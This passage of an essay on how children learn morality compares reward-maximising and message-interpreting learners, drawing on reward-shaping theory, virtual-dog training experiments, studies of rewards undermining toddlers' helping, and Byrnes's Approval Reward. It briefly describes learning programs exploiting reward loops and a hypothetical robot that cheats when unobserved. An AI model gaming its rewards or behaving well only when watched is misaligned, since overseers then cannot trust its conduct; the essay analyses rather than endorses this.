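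Such a loop is called a positive reward cycle, because it brings the learner back to its starting point with a net gain. The owner can break it by punishing the step back. With a penalty of 1 for that step, pacing is worth only about 0.53, so the dog goes home. Any penalty above 0.71 is enough for this dog, but a more patient dog with a discount factor of 0.99 needs one above 0.97. A very impatient dog, with a factor below about 0.62, would go home without any punishment, but it would also be bad at learning anything for which the reward comes much later. A time limit need not help, since a dog that knows when the session ends can do a few laps first and then go in.

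The girl with the truck could find a similar loop. If the teacher praises every turn she gives the boy and ignores how she gets the truck back, she earns the most praise by giving it to him, grabbing it, and giving it to him again. Parents who praise every apology but ignore the offences give a child who maximises praise a reason to hit her brother so that she can say sorry.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to avoid the problem. The teacher gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, which works like height on a hill. For a move from state s to state s′, she adds the reward

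F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so that the learner earns something for climbing and pays for coming down. Let the potential be −2 where the dog starts, −1 after one step, and 0 in the house. The two steps home then earn 1.1 and 1, and the step back costs 0.8. Going straight home is worth 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.0, and pacing for ever is also worth 2.0. The added rewards give the dog no reason to prefer either, so its choice depends on whatever else it wants. If being in the house is worth 1 to the dog, it goes in.

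| What the dog gets | Going straight home | Pacing for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a step towards the house, 0 for a step back | 1.9 | 5.26 |
| 1 for a step towards the house, −1 for a step back | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| Potential-based rewards only | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Potential-based rewards, and a house worth 1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that rewards of this form never change which policy is best. It also proves that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, may make a worse policy look best unless the teacher knows more about the environment. Ng and his co-authors traced some well-known failures in training computer programs to added rewards that did not come from a potential. One program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the same reward again and again.

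Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner given potential-based rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its value estimates. The rewards therefore work like a good first guess, which limits their use in moral formation. If the girl already likes to see the boy happy, well-designed praise can help her discover sooner that sharing makes him happy. But if she would rather have the truck, potential-based praise will never make sharing the best policy for her. To change her conduct, the teacher would have to use other rewards, keep them up, and watch for loops, or find a way to change what she wants.

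Potential-based rewards also require the teacher to score every move consistently, including every kind of backsliding. Ho and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a computer program can avoid loops by delivering feedback automatically over the whole environment, but that choosing the right feedback during a live interaction takes heavy computation. Nursery teachers don't work out their praise this way, so if children maximised reward, ordinary praise should constantly produce loops.

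### Training virtual dogs

The researchers used positive reward cycles to find out what people expect of a learner. Someone who thinks of feedback as an incentive should avoid creating these cycles, or at least stop rewarding one when the learner begins to exploit it, but a cycle does no harm if the person thinks of feedback as a message. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) reported the first two experiments of this kind, and the 2019 paper added five more.

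In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online trained a "school" of cartoon dogs in a yard of nine tiles. A dog was supposed to start in the bottom left corner, walk up the side and along the top to the house, and keep out of the flower garden on the other four tiles. Each participant saw 24 dogs take one step each and responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. The researchers also asked which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would accept, which let them check whether each participant had rewarded a loop that their own answers implied a dog would want to repeat.

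Of the 39 participants with usable data, 36 had rewarded at least one such loop. The longest loop took a dog up the path, down through the garden and back to the start, and on average it earned the dog a net 1.20, a little more than the top reward for a single step. Fifteen participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the message theory predicts, but another 16 rewarded a dog for stepping onto any path tile, even if it was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. The results are strong evidence that people design incentives poorly, but weaker evidence that they all send the same sort of message.

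People may use words as messages and biscuits as incentives, in which case a scale containing both would confuse the result. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could choose only physical responses, such as a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit, and half could choose only scolding or praise. Almost the same number rewarded loops in each group, 36 of 40 with physical responses and 35 of 40 with words.

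A sensible trainer might also reward every small success at first and then taper off. In the next two experiments, each participant trained a single dog that was programmed to improve whatever the participant did. After two days of perfect performance, the dog walked the long loop, and the 37 participants analyzed still gave it a net reward averaging 0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop, and the net reward fell to 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero. This is the best result for the incentive theory, because people reduced their rewards as the dog improved. But they did so slowly, and at the end they were still rewarding the steps along the way, when a competent designer of incentives would have made the net reward for the loop clearly negative.

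In the last three experiments, the learners really learned. Each experiment had 180 participants, divided among six algorithms, four of them maximisers and two interpreters. Each participant had ten short "days" to train their learner. Ho and colleagues first checked that the task was fair by writing a program that rewarded a learner only for entering the house and punished it for going the wrong way. This program trained all six algorithms.

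Human teachers got all six to stay on the path, but were much better at getting the interpreters to finish the task. Many of the maximisers walked back and forth along the path and collected praise. Participants did not respond by cutting rewards for intermediate steps any more for maximisers than for interpreters. In one experiment, they gave slightly more of these rewards to maximisers that could plan ahead than to those that could not. Generally, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the harder people found it to train. The results were similar when the dog made no random moves, and when the learner was a cartoon four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without treading mud into a white carpet.

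### Punishments that cost nothing

Punishment has to harm the offender to work as an incentive, and more harm should deter better, but it may not need to do any harm to work as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment to be as effective as a harmful one, provided that it communicates. An earlier version of the work, *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, adds that in some situations people consistently prefer the harmless punishment.

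These results concern what people expect punishment to do, which may differ from what it does. A reward theorist can also object that disapproval is itself unpleasant. The teacher's frown takes away none of the girl's toys or time, but she may dislike it more than losing a biscuit. To separate the effect of the message from the effect of its unpleasantness, an experimenter would need a punishment that the offender understands but does not mind, and would then test whether it changes the offender's conduct.

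People who punish seem to care whether the offender has understood. In studies that Ho and colleagues describe, people who had punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the wrongdoer showed he had taken the punishment as a message. His suffering alone was not enough. Punishments may also differ in what they communicate. Mott and Solomon, in *Undoing harm*, distinguish punishments that seek to harm the person from those directed at the action. When the teacher takes the truck from the girl and gives it back to the boy, she partly undoes the grab. If she also made the girl stand in a corner, the girl might reasonably think the teacher was angry with her and not just with what she had done.

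### Do children read the message?

The experiments with dogs show what kind of learner teachers assume they have, but a parent could be wrong about her child. Ho and colleagues argue that parents are probably right. Human feedback is full of loops that a learner could exploit for reward, and children and dogs are good at maximising rewards, yet people manage to teach them. Ho and colleagues reason that either feedback is useless or the learners take it as a message. But parents also explain, demonstrate and physically steer their children, so they may succeed in spite of their feedback. A parent who saw a child pacing up and down for praise would also say something, which the participants could not do. Ho and colleagues accept that nobody has yet tested whether parents create loops that real children exploit.

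Some evidence does come from learners. In the 1980s and 1990s, Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others studied what pupils conclude from praise. When pupils thought the teacher did not know how able they were, they took praise well and criticism badly. When they thought the teacher did know, the effect reversed. Praise from a teacher who knows a pupil well can suggest that the teacher expected little, and criticism can suggest that the teacher thinks the pupil could do better. A theory in which praise is simply a reward cannot easily explain why the same words please in one case and disappoint in the other. The 2019 model cannot explain it either, because its interpreter uses feedback only to learn whether an action was correct. Ho and colleagues say that she would also need beliefs about what the teacher thinks of her.

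Much younger children can work out intentions from behaviour. Eighteen-month-olds who watch an adult try and fail to do something will copy what the adult was trying to do, even though they have never seen it done. Older children copy an action more closely when the adult signals that she is teaching them, for instance by making eye contact. These children have the abilities needed to interpret approval and correction as messages. However, the studies involved demonstrations, and a child who can interpret a demonstration may still respond to a smile as a reward rather than a message.

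Other animals provide an indirect test of whether feedback works mainly as a message. If it does, animals that are poor at reading intentions should rarely use it to teach, however well they learn from food and pain. Biologists once expected to find such teaching throughout the animal kingdom, but by 2017 they had found very little. Adult meerkats bring their pups dead or disabled scorpions to practise on, but this gives the pups a chance to learn without evaluating what they do. Some macaque mothers pucker their lips to encourage their infants to walk, but in twelve weeks of observation, encouraged infants walked significantly more than the others in only one week. The closest case is the cowbird. A female flicks her wing at a song she likes, and the male then sings it more often, but she does this only in courtship. Ho and colleagues allow that researchers may have failed to detect other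 cases. Animals might also avoid punishing one another because it is dangerous, not because they are poor at reading intentions.

### What the teacher wants and what is right

The message theory gives feedback an important place in moral learning and helps with some of the old difficulties. It could explain, for instance, why firm and predictable rules helped some of the aggressive boys in Patterson's studies, since a parent who punishes often but unpredictably tells a child little about what is wrong. A defender of the reward account can still call the process shaping, because feedback still changes the girl's conduct. But on this theory the change depends mostly on her understanding of other people, and as Railton argued, she must already have much of that understanding.

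Reward still has a role in the theory. Ho and colleagues note that praise can mean "correct" and scolding "incorrect" only because people like praise and dislike scolding. If the signals were arbitrary, a community could just as easily use biscuits to mean "wrong" and shocks to mean "right", which is hard to imagine. So even a learner who treats praise as a message may rely on its being pleasant to know what it means.

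The tasks in the experiments also differ from moral ones. Stepping into the flower bed is wrong only because the owner does not want the dog there. When the girl grabs the truck and the boy cries, she can learn from his tears that grabbing upsets him, which is true whatever the teacher thinks. The interpreter in the model cannot learn this way, because all her evidence about what is correct comes from the teacher. Experiments on children can test whether they separate what is wrong from what adults disapprove of.

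Moral lessons are also much harder to guess. In the yard of nine tiles, an interpreter with no prior assumptions has to choose among 2,592 policies, one for each way of assigning steps to the tiles outside the house. At nursery, the same few smiles are compatible with "share", "share trucks", "do what this teacher likes" and "give things to boys who look sad". The girl can't use the feedback to choose among rules that agree on everything she has done so far, so her choice depends on P(π\*), how likely she thought each rule was before the teacher responded. Prior assumptions made a difference even in the yard. In all three experiments with real learning algorithms, people were less successful overall with interpreters that initially assumed some tiles were good and others bad than with interpreters that gave every policy the same initial probability. A theory of moral learning therefore has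 to explain why children find some rules more natural than others, which the model takes as given.

The model also takes the girl's motive as given. The maximiser shares because she wants praise. The interpreter works out what the teacher wants and then does it, because that is the model's last step. A real child can understand that her teacher wants her to share and still keep the truck. Value feedback offers one explanation of why she would share, which is that she trusts the teacher to know what will turn out well for her, as a child may trust a loving parent. That doesn't fully explain Allen's case, because he came to care about clear writing and not only about his mentor's opinion. Ho and colleagues describe this change and give reasons why it would be useful, but the formula for the interpreter does not produce it, because it ends with a belief about the mentor's target.

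That belief may be correct even if the target is bad. A boy whose parents smile when he steals can interpret their feedback correctly and become a skilled thief. If he were better at reading adults, he would only learn to steal faster. The mechanism could therefore explain how children acquire the standards around them, but becoming good also requires good standards or the ability to question them.

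A more sophisticated interpreter could question these messages, because a punishment is evidence about the person who gives it as well as about the act. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) reports online experiments in which people observed an authority punishing someone in an imaginary society. According to *Learning from punishment*, an MIT article about the research, participants judged how wrong the act was, how much the authority cared about justice, how selfish it was, and whether it was biased for or against the person it punished. Their conclusions depended on their prior beliefs. Someone who trusts the authority may conclude that the act was worse than it seemed, while someone who suspects it of bias may conclude that it is abusing its power. The researchers' model reproduces both conclusions as reasonable inferences from the same punishment.

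A frown may be meant mainly for someone other than the child who receives it. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* describes people who decide whether to punish partly by considering what observers will think of their values and motives. The teacher may frown at the girl because the boy's mother has just come in. If the girl notices this, she has good reason to give the frown less weight. If she also notices that the teacher frowns at her for grabbing but never at the teacher's own son, she may conclude that the teacher is unfair, rather than that grabbing is wrong only for her. To reach that conclusion, she needs an idea of fairness that does not come from this teacher's approval. She might have learned it from another adult's approval, but then she would need a reason to think that adult was fair.

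## Why conduct lasts after the rewards stop

Whether the girl hands over the truck when the teacher is out of the room depends on why she has been sharing all year.

She may have been complying. Compliance means doing what another person wants because of what that person asks or may do, so it tends to end when the person leaves. The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska, who studied obedience in toddlers, also distinguished willing compliance from grudging compliance. She may have internalised the rule about turns, in which case she shares without supervision because she thinks she should, perhaps reluctantly. Or her motivation may be intrinsic, meaning that she shares for its own sake, because she likes playing with the boy or simply wants him to have a go. A real child can have all of these motives at once, and philosophers disagree about which of them are the right reasons to act on. Experiments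 address the narrower question of which conduct continues after adults stop responding to it.

The word "intrinsic" can mislead in a debate about reward. Psychologists often say that an intrinsically motivated act is rewarding in itself. In the update rule, such an act has a positive r that no adult supplies, so a reward learner can be intrinsically motivated. The reward account needs the further claim that adults' feedback made the learner intrinsically motivated.

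### Paying toddlers to help

The best-known experiment on this claim used very young children, who had had little time to learn that helping is rewarded. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) describe an experiment in which an adult rewarded toddlers for picking things up. The adult sat at a desk, writing a letter or tidying away paper balls, and dropped something on the floor. She stretched for it and made sounds of effort. For 15 seconds she looked only at the object, and for another 15 she named it and glanced between it and the child.

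If the child handed the object back, the adult responded in one of three ways. A third of the children got a toy cube, which the adult had held out in advance and now handed over with the words "For this, you get a cube." The cubes were worth having because they worked a machine that jingled. Another third got thanks and praise. With the rest, the adult took the object and carried on without a word. Once a child had helped five times, a second phase began, with nine more chances to help. To help now, the child had to leave a musical toy that lit up, and got nothing in return.

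| Response to the first five acts of help | Average trials needed to help five times | Later trials on which children helped |
|---|---|---|
| A cube | 6.2 | 53% |
| Praise | 5.3 | 81% |
| Nothing | 6.1 | 89% |

The children who had received cubes helped less than those who had received praise or no response. The difference between the praise and no-response groups was small enough to be due to chance. The cubes had not increased helping while they were being given, since the children who got nothing reached five acts of helping just as quickly.

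Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett demonstrated it in 1973 with preschoolers who liked drawing. Children who drew for a promised reward later drew less in their free time, while children who got the same reward as a surprise drew as much as ever. One explanation is that a child looks back at what she did, sees a reward big enough to explain it, and concludes that she did it for the reward. Another is that she feels controlled by the reward. Both explanations seem to require complex thinking for a 20-month-old. Warneken and Tomasello suggest more simply that a child who is offered a reward comes to see helping as a means to something better.

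The update rule predicts a different result. Suppose that helping is worth 0.5 to a toddler even without a reward, and that a cube adds 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, five rewarded acts raise the value of helping from 0.5 to about 1.17. When the cubes stop, the value falls back towards 0.5 but never below it. A child who has been rewarded should therefore help at least as much as a child who never was. A defender of the reward account could add that losing an expected cube is unpleasant, and that the child comes to associate some of that unpleasantness with helping. This may be right, but it is an addition to the rule and needs separate testing.

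The message theory explains this more easily. An adult who pays for help tells the child, in effect, that helping is the kind of thing people do for pay, so when she stops paying, the child sees no reason to continue.

The experiment was small, with 12 children in each group. Two of the 12 who had received cubes stopped helping altogether, and the other ten still helped on about 64 per cent of trials. The experiment took place in one session, so the results do not show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The sample also left out 18 children, of whom eight would not leave their parent, five never helped, and five helped too rarely to reach the second phase. The findings therefore concern toddlers who were keen to help before anyone offered them a cube.

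### Marbles, dice and stickers

The girl with the truck has to learn to share, which means giving up the thing she shares, not just the few seconds of play it takes to pick up a pen. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) reports two studies of this kind of sharing, with 48 children in each. A child and a puppet pulled on the two ends of a rope to bring marbles within reach, and each fed the marbles to a "monster" box. By design, three marbles rolled to the child and only one to the puppet. In the first study, the puppet complained that it had only one and, if necessary, asked for another. When the child gave up a marble, the puppet praised her, said nothing, or gave her a gift it had promised beforehand, such as a balloon or a rubber bracelet.

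Then the gifts and praise stopped, and the child faced three tests. In the first, she went on working for marbles with the puppet. In the second, an adult simply gave her three dice and the puppet one. In the third, the adult gave her six stickers and let her decide whether to share them. Children who had earned gifts shared fewer marbles than the other children. No child in the gift group shared a die, although few children in any group did. Five of the 16 children in the gift group kept all their stickers, compared with one child in the praised group and none in the group that had received no response.

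The children had never been rewarded for sharing dice or stickers. If the effect came only from losing the reward for sharing marbles, it should have been limited to marbles. Its spread to dice and stickers suggests that the gifts changed how the children approached sharing with this partner.

It may also have changed how they felt about the partner. The puppet had announced that it would give no more gifts, though plenty were left in the box, and a child might well decide to stop being generous to it. The researchers therefore ran the second study, in which an adult outside the game gave the gifts and praise, and the puppet treated every child alike. The effects were in the same direction but weaker. For the marbles, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance, though it was clear when the researchers combined the two studies. As before, children who had earned gifts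 shared fewer dice than praised children. They gave about as many stickers as the others, but they needed an average of 2.9 prompts before they gave any, compared with 0.9 for praised children and 1.3 for children who had received no response.

Another possible explanation is that some of the paid children were holding out for a better offer and had not lost the wish to share. In the pilot tests, children who were unsure whether a gift was coming simply waited. Ulber and colleagues also accept that they cannot say where the wish to share came from. It may have been there from the start, or the children may have internalised it during their first three years, helped by a good deal of parental approval.

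### When rewards undermine and when they help

Older children have had more experience of being rewarded for good behaviour. *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2013) describes a study by Richard Fabes and colleagues (1989) in which school-age children could help sick children in hospital. Rewards increased their helping at first but reduced it once the rewards had stopped. This drop occurred mainly in children whose mothers liked to use rewards at home. Among children whose mothers disliked rewards, being rewarded made no notable difference. The researchers took this to mean that children learn at home how to react to a reward. For example, a girl who regularly gets sweets for good behaviour may learn to expect something in return for it. But the study can't show that the mothers' use of rewards caused the difference,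 since mothers may turn to rewards because their children are hard to persuade by other means.

A much larger experiment seems at first to contradict these findings. Hao and Du (2021), in *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations*, gave 477 Chinese children aged three to five a box-sorting task. A child in hospital wanted to play a card game, and somebody had to sort 80 red and green cards first. Each child could sort cards or play with toys while the experimenter left the room for two minutes. Before leaving, she gave some children one of four reasons to help: the sick child was miserable, it is right to help others, teachers praise children who help, or she would give them stickers. Each reason led children to sort more cards than those who heard none.

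The sentence about the sick child's misery had the largest effect (0.40) on the researchers' measure, followed by stickers (0.27), the moral rule (0.16) and praise (0.15). The sentence about misery became even more effective at age five, whereas stickers had about the same effect at every age.

The important difference between Hao and Du's study and the earlier ones is when the researchers measured helping. Hao and Du counted cards while the stickers were still on offer, and did not check what the children did without them. Stickers may well increase helping today and reduce it next week, as the rewards did in the study by Fabes and colleagues. Hao and Du attribute the difference in results to the earlier researchers rewarding children only after they had helped, which led the children to think they had helped for the reward. This cannot be the explanation, because the toddlers saw the cube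 and the three-year-olds heard about the gift before they did anything.

*Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (Zapata Ramírez, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, tried to repeat the toddler experiment with 51 four-year-olds in Medellín, Colombia, using toy banknotes as the reward, and found no sign that rewards undermined helping. All 18 children who had received banknotes went on to help on all nine unpaid trials, as did nearly all the other children. Zapata Ramírez attributes the difference from the original result to age, since four-year-olds have learned more about what people expect of them. The difference could also arise because the experimenter gave the banknote after the child had helped, without showing it beforehand, so at least the first one came as a surprise. Toy money may also have been less exciting than a jingling machine, and picking up a pen may be so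 easy for a four-year-old that she will do it even with a weakened motive.

Researchers have also disputed for decades whether rewards harm motivation in general. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments in 1999 and concluded that tangible rewards reduce later interest in an activity if people expect them and have to do something to get them. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had argued in 1994 that the harm was rare and easy to avoid, and in 2001, with Katherine Banko, they published a new analysis subtitled "The Myth Continues". But they too found harm when people already liked the activity, expected a tangible reward, and got it more or less regardless of how well they did. For dull activities, they found that rewards increased interest. Most of the evidence on both sides came from activities that benefit nobody else, such as puzzles and drawing.

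Undermining is thus most likely when a child already wants to do the thing, an adult promises her something material, and the promises then stop. The girl in September did not meet the first condition, because she was grabbing the truck. Ulber and colleagues would have excluded her from their results, since they dropped any child who refused even once to share a marble in the first phase. Warneken and Tomasello accept that a reward may help a child like her. The experiments don't rule out a role for rewards in getting a reluctant child started, but they are evidence against the idea that children help and share only because someone has rewarded them.

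### Praising the act or the child

The teacher used smiles and kind words rather than balloons, and praise had much better results than gifts in these experiments. It did not detectably reduce toddlers' helping or three-year-olds' sharing. It also did not increase either compared with children who heard nothing, although many of those children already helped or shared so often that there was little room for improvement.

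Sharing that adults encourage with praise may not last. In a 1979 study that Warneken and Tomasello describe, an adult trained four- and five-year-olds to share. The children watched someone receive praise for sharing, then practised and received praise themselves. Afterwards, they shared more during free play when the trainer was there, but went back to their earlier level of sharing when she wasn't. The children were simply complying, and their training was close to what the girl's teacher was doing.

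Studies of families do not show much benefit from praise either. In one study, toddlers whose parents more often rewarded or praised them for doing a kind thing on request were less kind to other children two years later. The praise may not have caused this, since less helpful toddlers may have needed more requests and encouragement in the first place.

Praising a child's character can have a longer effect than praising the act. Joan Grusec and Erica Redler (1980) gave children a chance to donate some of their winnings from a game to poor children. They told some of the donors that giving was a nice thing to do, and others that they were helpful people. Both kinds of praise increased donations in the same task, but only telling children they were helpful people carried over to a different task or a later occasion, and only in children of about eight to ten.

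This result is hard to explain by the amount of praise alone, since both remarks were pleasant and came from the same adult. But "That was a nice thing to do" describes one donation, while "You are a helpful person" also applies to tomorrow and to tasks the adult has never mentioned. A child can use the second remark only if she thinks of people as having lasting traits, which may be why it did not work on the younger children. Mills and Grusec (1989), in *Cognitive, Affective, and Behavioral Consequences of Praising Altruism*, found a similar pattern in eight- and nine-year-olds. Children shared more and thought better of themselves when their character was praised, but not when the praise left character out.

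The same technique has worked outside morality. In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, researchers repeatedly told second-grade pupils that they were good at maths or worked hard at it. This improved their results more than urging them to do so. The suggested reason is that urging a child to work hard implies that she doesn't. But plain reinforcement for solving problems also worked well in that study, so messages about character are not the only way to change behaviour.

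Praising the child also has disadvantages. Corpus and Lepper (2007) point out that general praise is easier to reject than specific praise. The girl can hardly deny that she gave the boy a turn, but if her teacher calls her a generous person, she may remember yesterday's grab. If she accepts the description, the next grab may trouble her more, as evidence about what she is really like. Henderlong and Lepper (2002), in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, reject the view of praise as verbal reinforcement for reasons like these. In their review, praise could increase intrinsic motivation, reduce it or have no effect. It helped most when the child thought it sincere, when it attributed her performance to causes she could control, when it left her feeling that she was acting freely, and when it did not rely on comparing her with other children.

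### An audience in the head

A defender of the reward account can reply that the rewards never stopped. After the teacher leaves the room, the girl still pictures her smiling, and the picture is pleasant. On this view, a person who behaves well in private is still being rewarded by the approval she imagines.

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) gives this old idea a detailed modern form. Steven Byrnes, who studies human motivation to work out how to build safe artificial intelligence, proposes that the brain has an innate source of reward, which he calls Approval Reward. It makes people feel good when their friends, or people they admire, seem to feel good about them, and bad when those people disapprove. Imagining the approval also feels good, and we sometimes call this feeling pride. Imagined approval brings only "a faint echo" of the real thing, but it is effortless and immediate, and Byrnes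 guesses that some people turn their attention to it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

In Byrnes's theory, imagining the teacher's smile gives the girl a real reward, so the thought can keep shaping her conduct even if the teacher never comes back to praise her. If the thought only made her expect praise, its effect should fade as she learned that no praise followed. Byrnes explains the difference with an example about spiders in a companion post, *Social drives 1*. The brain can have a built-in alarm for a spider in plain view, but evolution could not build one for a spider that a person merely knows is nearby. If fear of the hidden spider were only a learned expectation, it would fade, because the person could shut their eyes, feel no alarm, and learn that all was well. Byrnes concludes that the alarm itself must spread to similar situations, including ones that exist only in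 thought. Thinking of the spider then sets off a real punishment signal, so the fear does not depend on an expectation that could be unlearned.

In the update rule, r stays above zero after the teacher leaves if the girl still imagines approval. The earlier example assumed that r fell to zero when the praise ended, and she shared four more times before keeping the truck, which was worth 0.3 to her. If imagined approval is worth 0.2, she shares seven more times. If it is worth 0.4, the value of sharing settles at 0.4, above the value of keeping the truck, and she never stops. Whether the conduct lasts depends on how strong imagined approval is. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward still counts against breaking a norm when someone is sure that nobody will find out, "at least in the short term", but perhaps only a little.

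The theory could explain why Allen kept writing clearly after his mentor stopped reading his work. Byrnes could say that Allen still enjoys his mentor's approval, but now supplies it himself. Byrnes describes a similar experience of his own. When someone he respects compliments one of his posts, he feels an urge to reread it, and he eventually realised that he was imagining that person reading along and liking each paragraph.

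It also concedes a good deal to the critics of reward. In a later post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He thinks the robot would not learn to take pride in following them. It would learn to want someone to notice it following them, and would cheat when that was easier. If he is right, ordinary shaping would teach a girl to share when the teacher is looking. For her to be proud of sharing in private, she must also have a social drive that no teacher put there. The teacher's approval then teaches her which acts to be proud of, but does not create her capacity for pride.

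Imagined approval can explain lasting conduct, rather than just redescribe it, only if someone could find out when that approval was absent. Canigueral and Hamilton review some brain evidence for the general idea, from studies in which regions involved in reward became active when people expected to make a good impression. But those people were presenting themselves to real observers, and the theory requires the same brain activity when someone does a good deed that nobody will ever hear about.

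Toddlers provide a better test. If they help in order to enjoy a parent's approval, real or imagined, then they should help more with a parent in the room, because real approval is stronger than imagined approval. In a 2013 study, Warneken and Tomasello had parents of 36 two-year-olds encourage the child to help, watch in silence, or wait behind a curtain. The children in all three groups took about the same number of trials to help five times. Later, with all the parents behind the curtain, children whose parents had encouraged them helped on 84 per cent of trials, compared with 89 per cent for those whose parents had watched and 92 per cent for those whose parents had been behind the curtain from the start. When the children got a toy at the end, they took it straight through the curtain to show their parents, so they knew where their parents were.

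In the first experiment, children helped nine times out of ten, which left little room for a parent to make a difference. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 48 children, in which helping took more effort and an unfamiliar woman ordered the child to help, encouraged the child, or stayed away. Helping fell to 65, 75 and 72 per cent respectively, but the groups still did not differ reliably. The adult who dropped things was always present, so the children might have wanted to please her, although she never thanked them. The researchers also could not rule out that two-year-olds had already internalised a norm of helping. Still, if approval drives early helping, the parent should have had some effect, and the researchers found none.

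Byrnes also describes a separate Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see her suffer. This could explain the toddlers' behavior without any audience, so he need not attribute it to imagined approval. Dewar (2020) cites an experiment in which 22-month-olds seemed happy when they gave things to others. Byrnes thinks sympathy is unreliable on its own, because the easiest way to stop feeling bad about a crying friend is to look away. People keep looking partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate. If the girl shares because she enjoys seeing the boy happy, imagined approval may help her keep sharing when her sympathy is weak without being her usual reason.

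The undermining experiments are harder for the theory to explain. If imagined approval sustains sharing, rewarding children with a few balloons should not weaken it. Byrnes could suggest that people admire help less when it is rewarded, so a gift reduces the child's pride in helping. An eight-year-old might well feel that way, but it is hard to believe that a toddler given a cube would.

The theory is most at risk of becoming untestable when it is applied to people who defy their surroundings. Byrnes writes that rebels are almost certainly still following norms, perhaps those of film characters or historical figures, or a norm that being unique is admirable. That will be true of many rebels. But if the audience can be anyone, living or fictional, and the rebel need not be aware of it, a theorist can supply an audience to explain any act, even that of the young vegetarians in meat-eating families.

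Approval alone also doesn't explain where the audience got its standards. A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that approval could keep people punishing those who break a norm but could not have started them doing it, since nobody would expect approval for punishing until punishment was already a familiar sign of what people value. Byrnes agreed that the first step needs other motives. People clash over things they want for their own reasons, others learn to read anger as a sign of what someone cares about, and only then does showing anger win approval. Sharing, too, must have begun with someone who cared whether the boy got a turn. If every child shared only because others would approve, and they approved only because others did, approval would not explain why they had settled on sharing rather than grabbing.

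The theory makes one prediction that an observer could check over time. Byrnes holds that people care about the opinions of those they like and admire, and he notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. So if the girl shares for imagined approval, her sharing should change when she comes to admire different people. If at seven she falls in with older children who think taking turns is babyish, she will imagine their disapproval instead of her old teacher's smile, and she will keep the truck. She might still share if her reason is that a boy is waiting for his turn, because that doesn't depend on what the older children think. She might also still share if she wants to deserve praise, which Adam Smith thought people want as well as praise itself.

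## Telling what is wrong from what is disapproved of

A child can want to deserve praise only if she can think an act good or bad apart from whether anyone praises it. It is not obvious how praise and blame could teach her to do that. The girl's teacher corrects her for hitting the boy and, at lunch, for eating rice with her fingers. From the corrections alone, she should learn that the teacher disapproves of both. Most adults see a difference between the two acts. Eating with fingers breaks a custom that not everyone shares, but hitting the boy hurts him whatever the custom is.

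In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel tested whether young children see this difference too. His teacher Lawrence Kohlberg thought they do not, and that to a child under six "wrong" means little more than "likely to be punished". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel based his test on two ideas from philosophy, that moral rules apply everywhere and that no authority can cancel them. An interviewer tells a child a short story, such as one in which a child pushes another off a swing or comes to school in pyjamas. The interviewer then asks whether the act was wrong and why, whether it would be wrong in another school or country, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

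Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, Turiel, Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and others asked many children such questions and got very consistent results. By their fourth birthday, most children said that hitting and stealing would be wrong even with permission, usually because someone got hurt. They said that chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name was wrong only where there was a rule against it. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, which counts more than 100 studies in this tradition, reports the same contrast in three-year-olds. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* reports that three-year-olds also act on it. They protest when a puppet tries to opt out of a moral rule, but not when it tries to opt out of a conventional one. Turiel and his colleagues concluded that children form separate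 ideas of morality, which concerns harm, justice and rights, and of convention, which helps people coordinate. This view is called social domain theory.

The findings suggest an argument against the reward account:

1. Adults respond to hitting and to eating with fingers in much the same way, by disapproving.
2. Children judge the two acts differently, because they think permission would make only one of them all right.
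3. A child who learned only from disapproval would judge two acts alike if adults disapproved of them alike.

It follows that children learn the difference from something other than disapproval. The argument is valid, but there are reasons to doubt each premise.

### Do children judge the two acts differently?

A recent experiment did not find that four-year-olds make this distinction. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) showed them short videos about children who hit someone, wore pyjamas to school, or took more chalk than another child. When a child in one group of 30 called an act bad, a recorded voice asked whether it would be okay if their teacher said it was. The children answered "not okay" for 70 per cent of the harmful acts, 64 per cent of the breaches of convention and 68 per cent of the unequal shares, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

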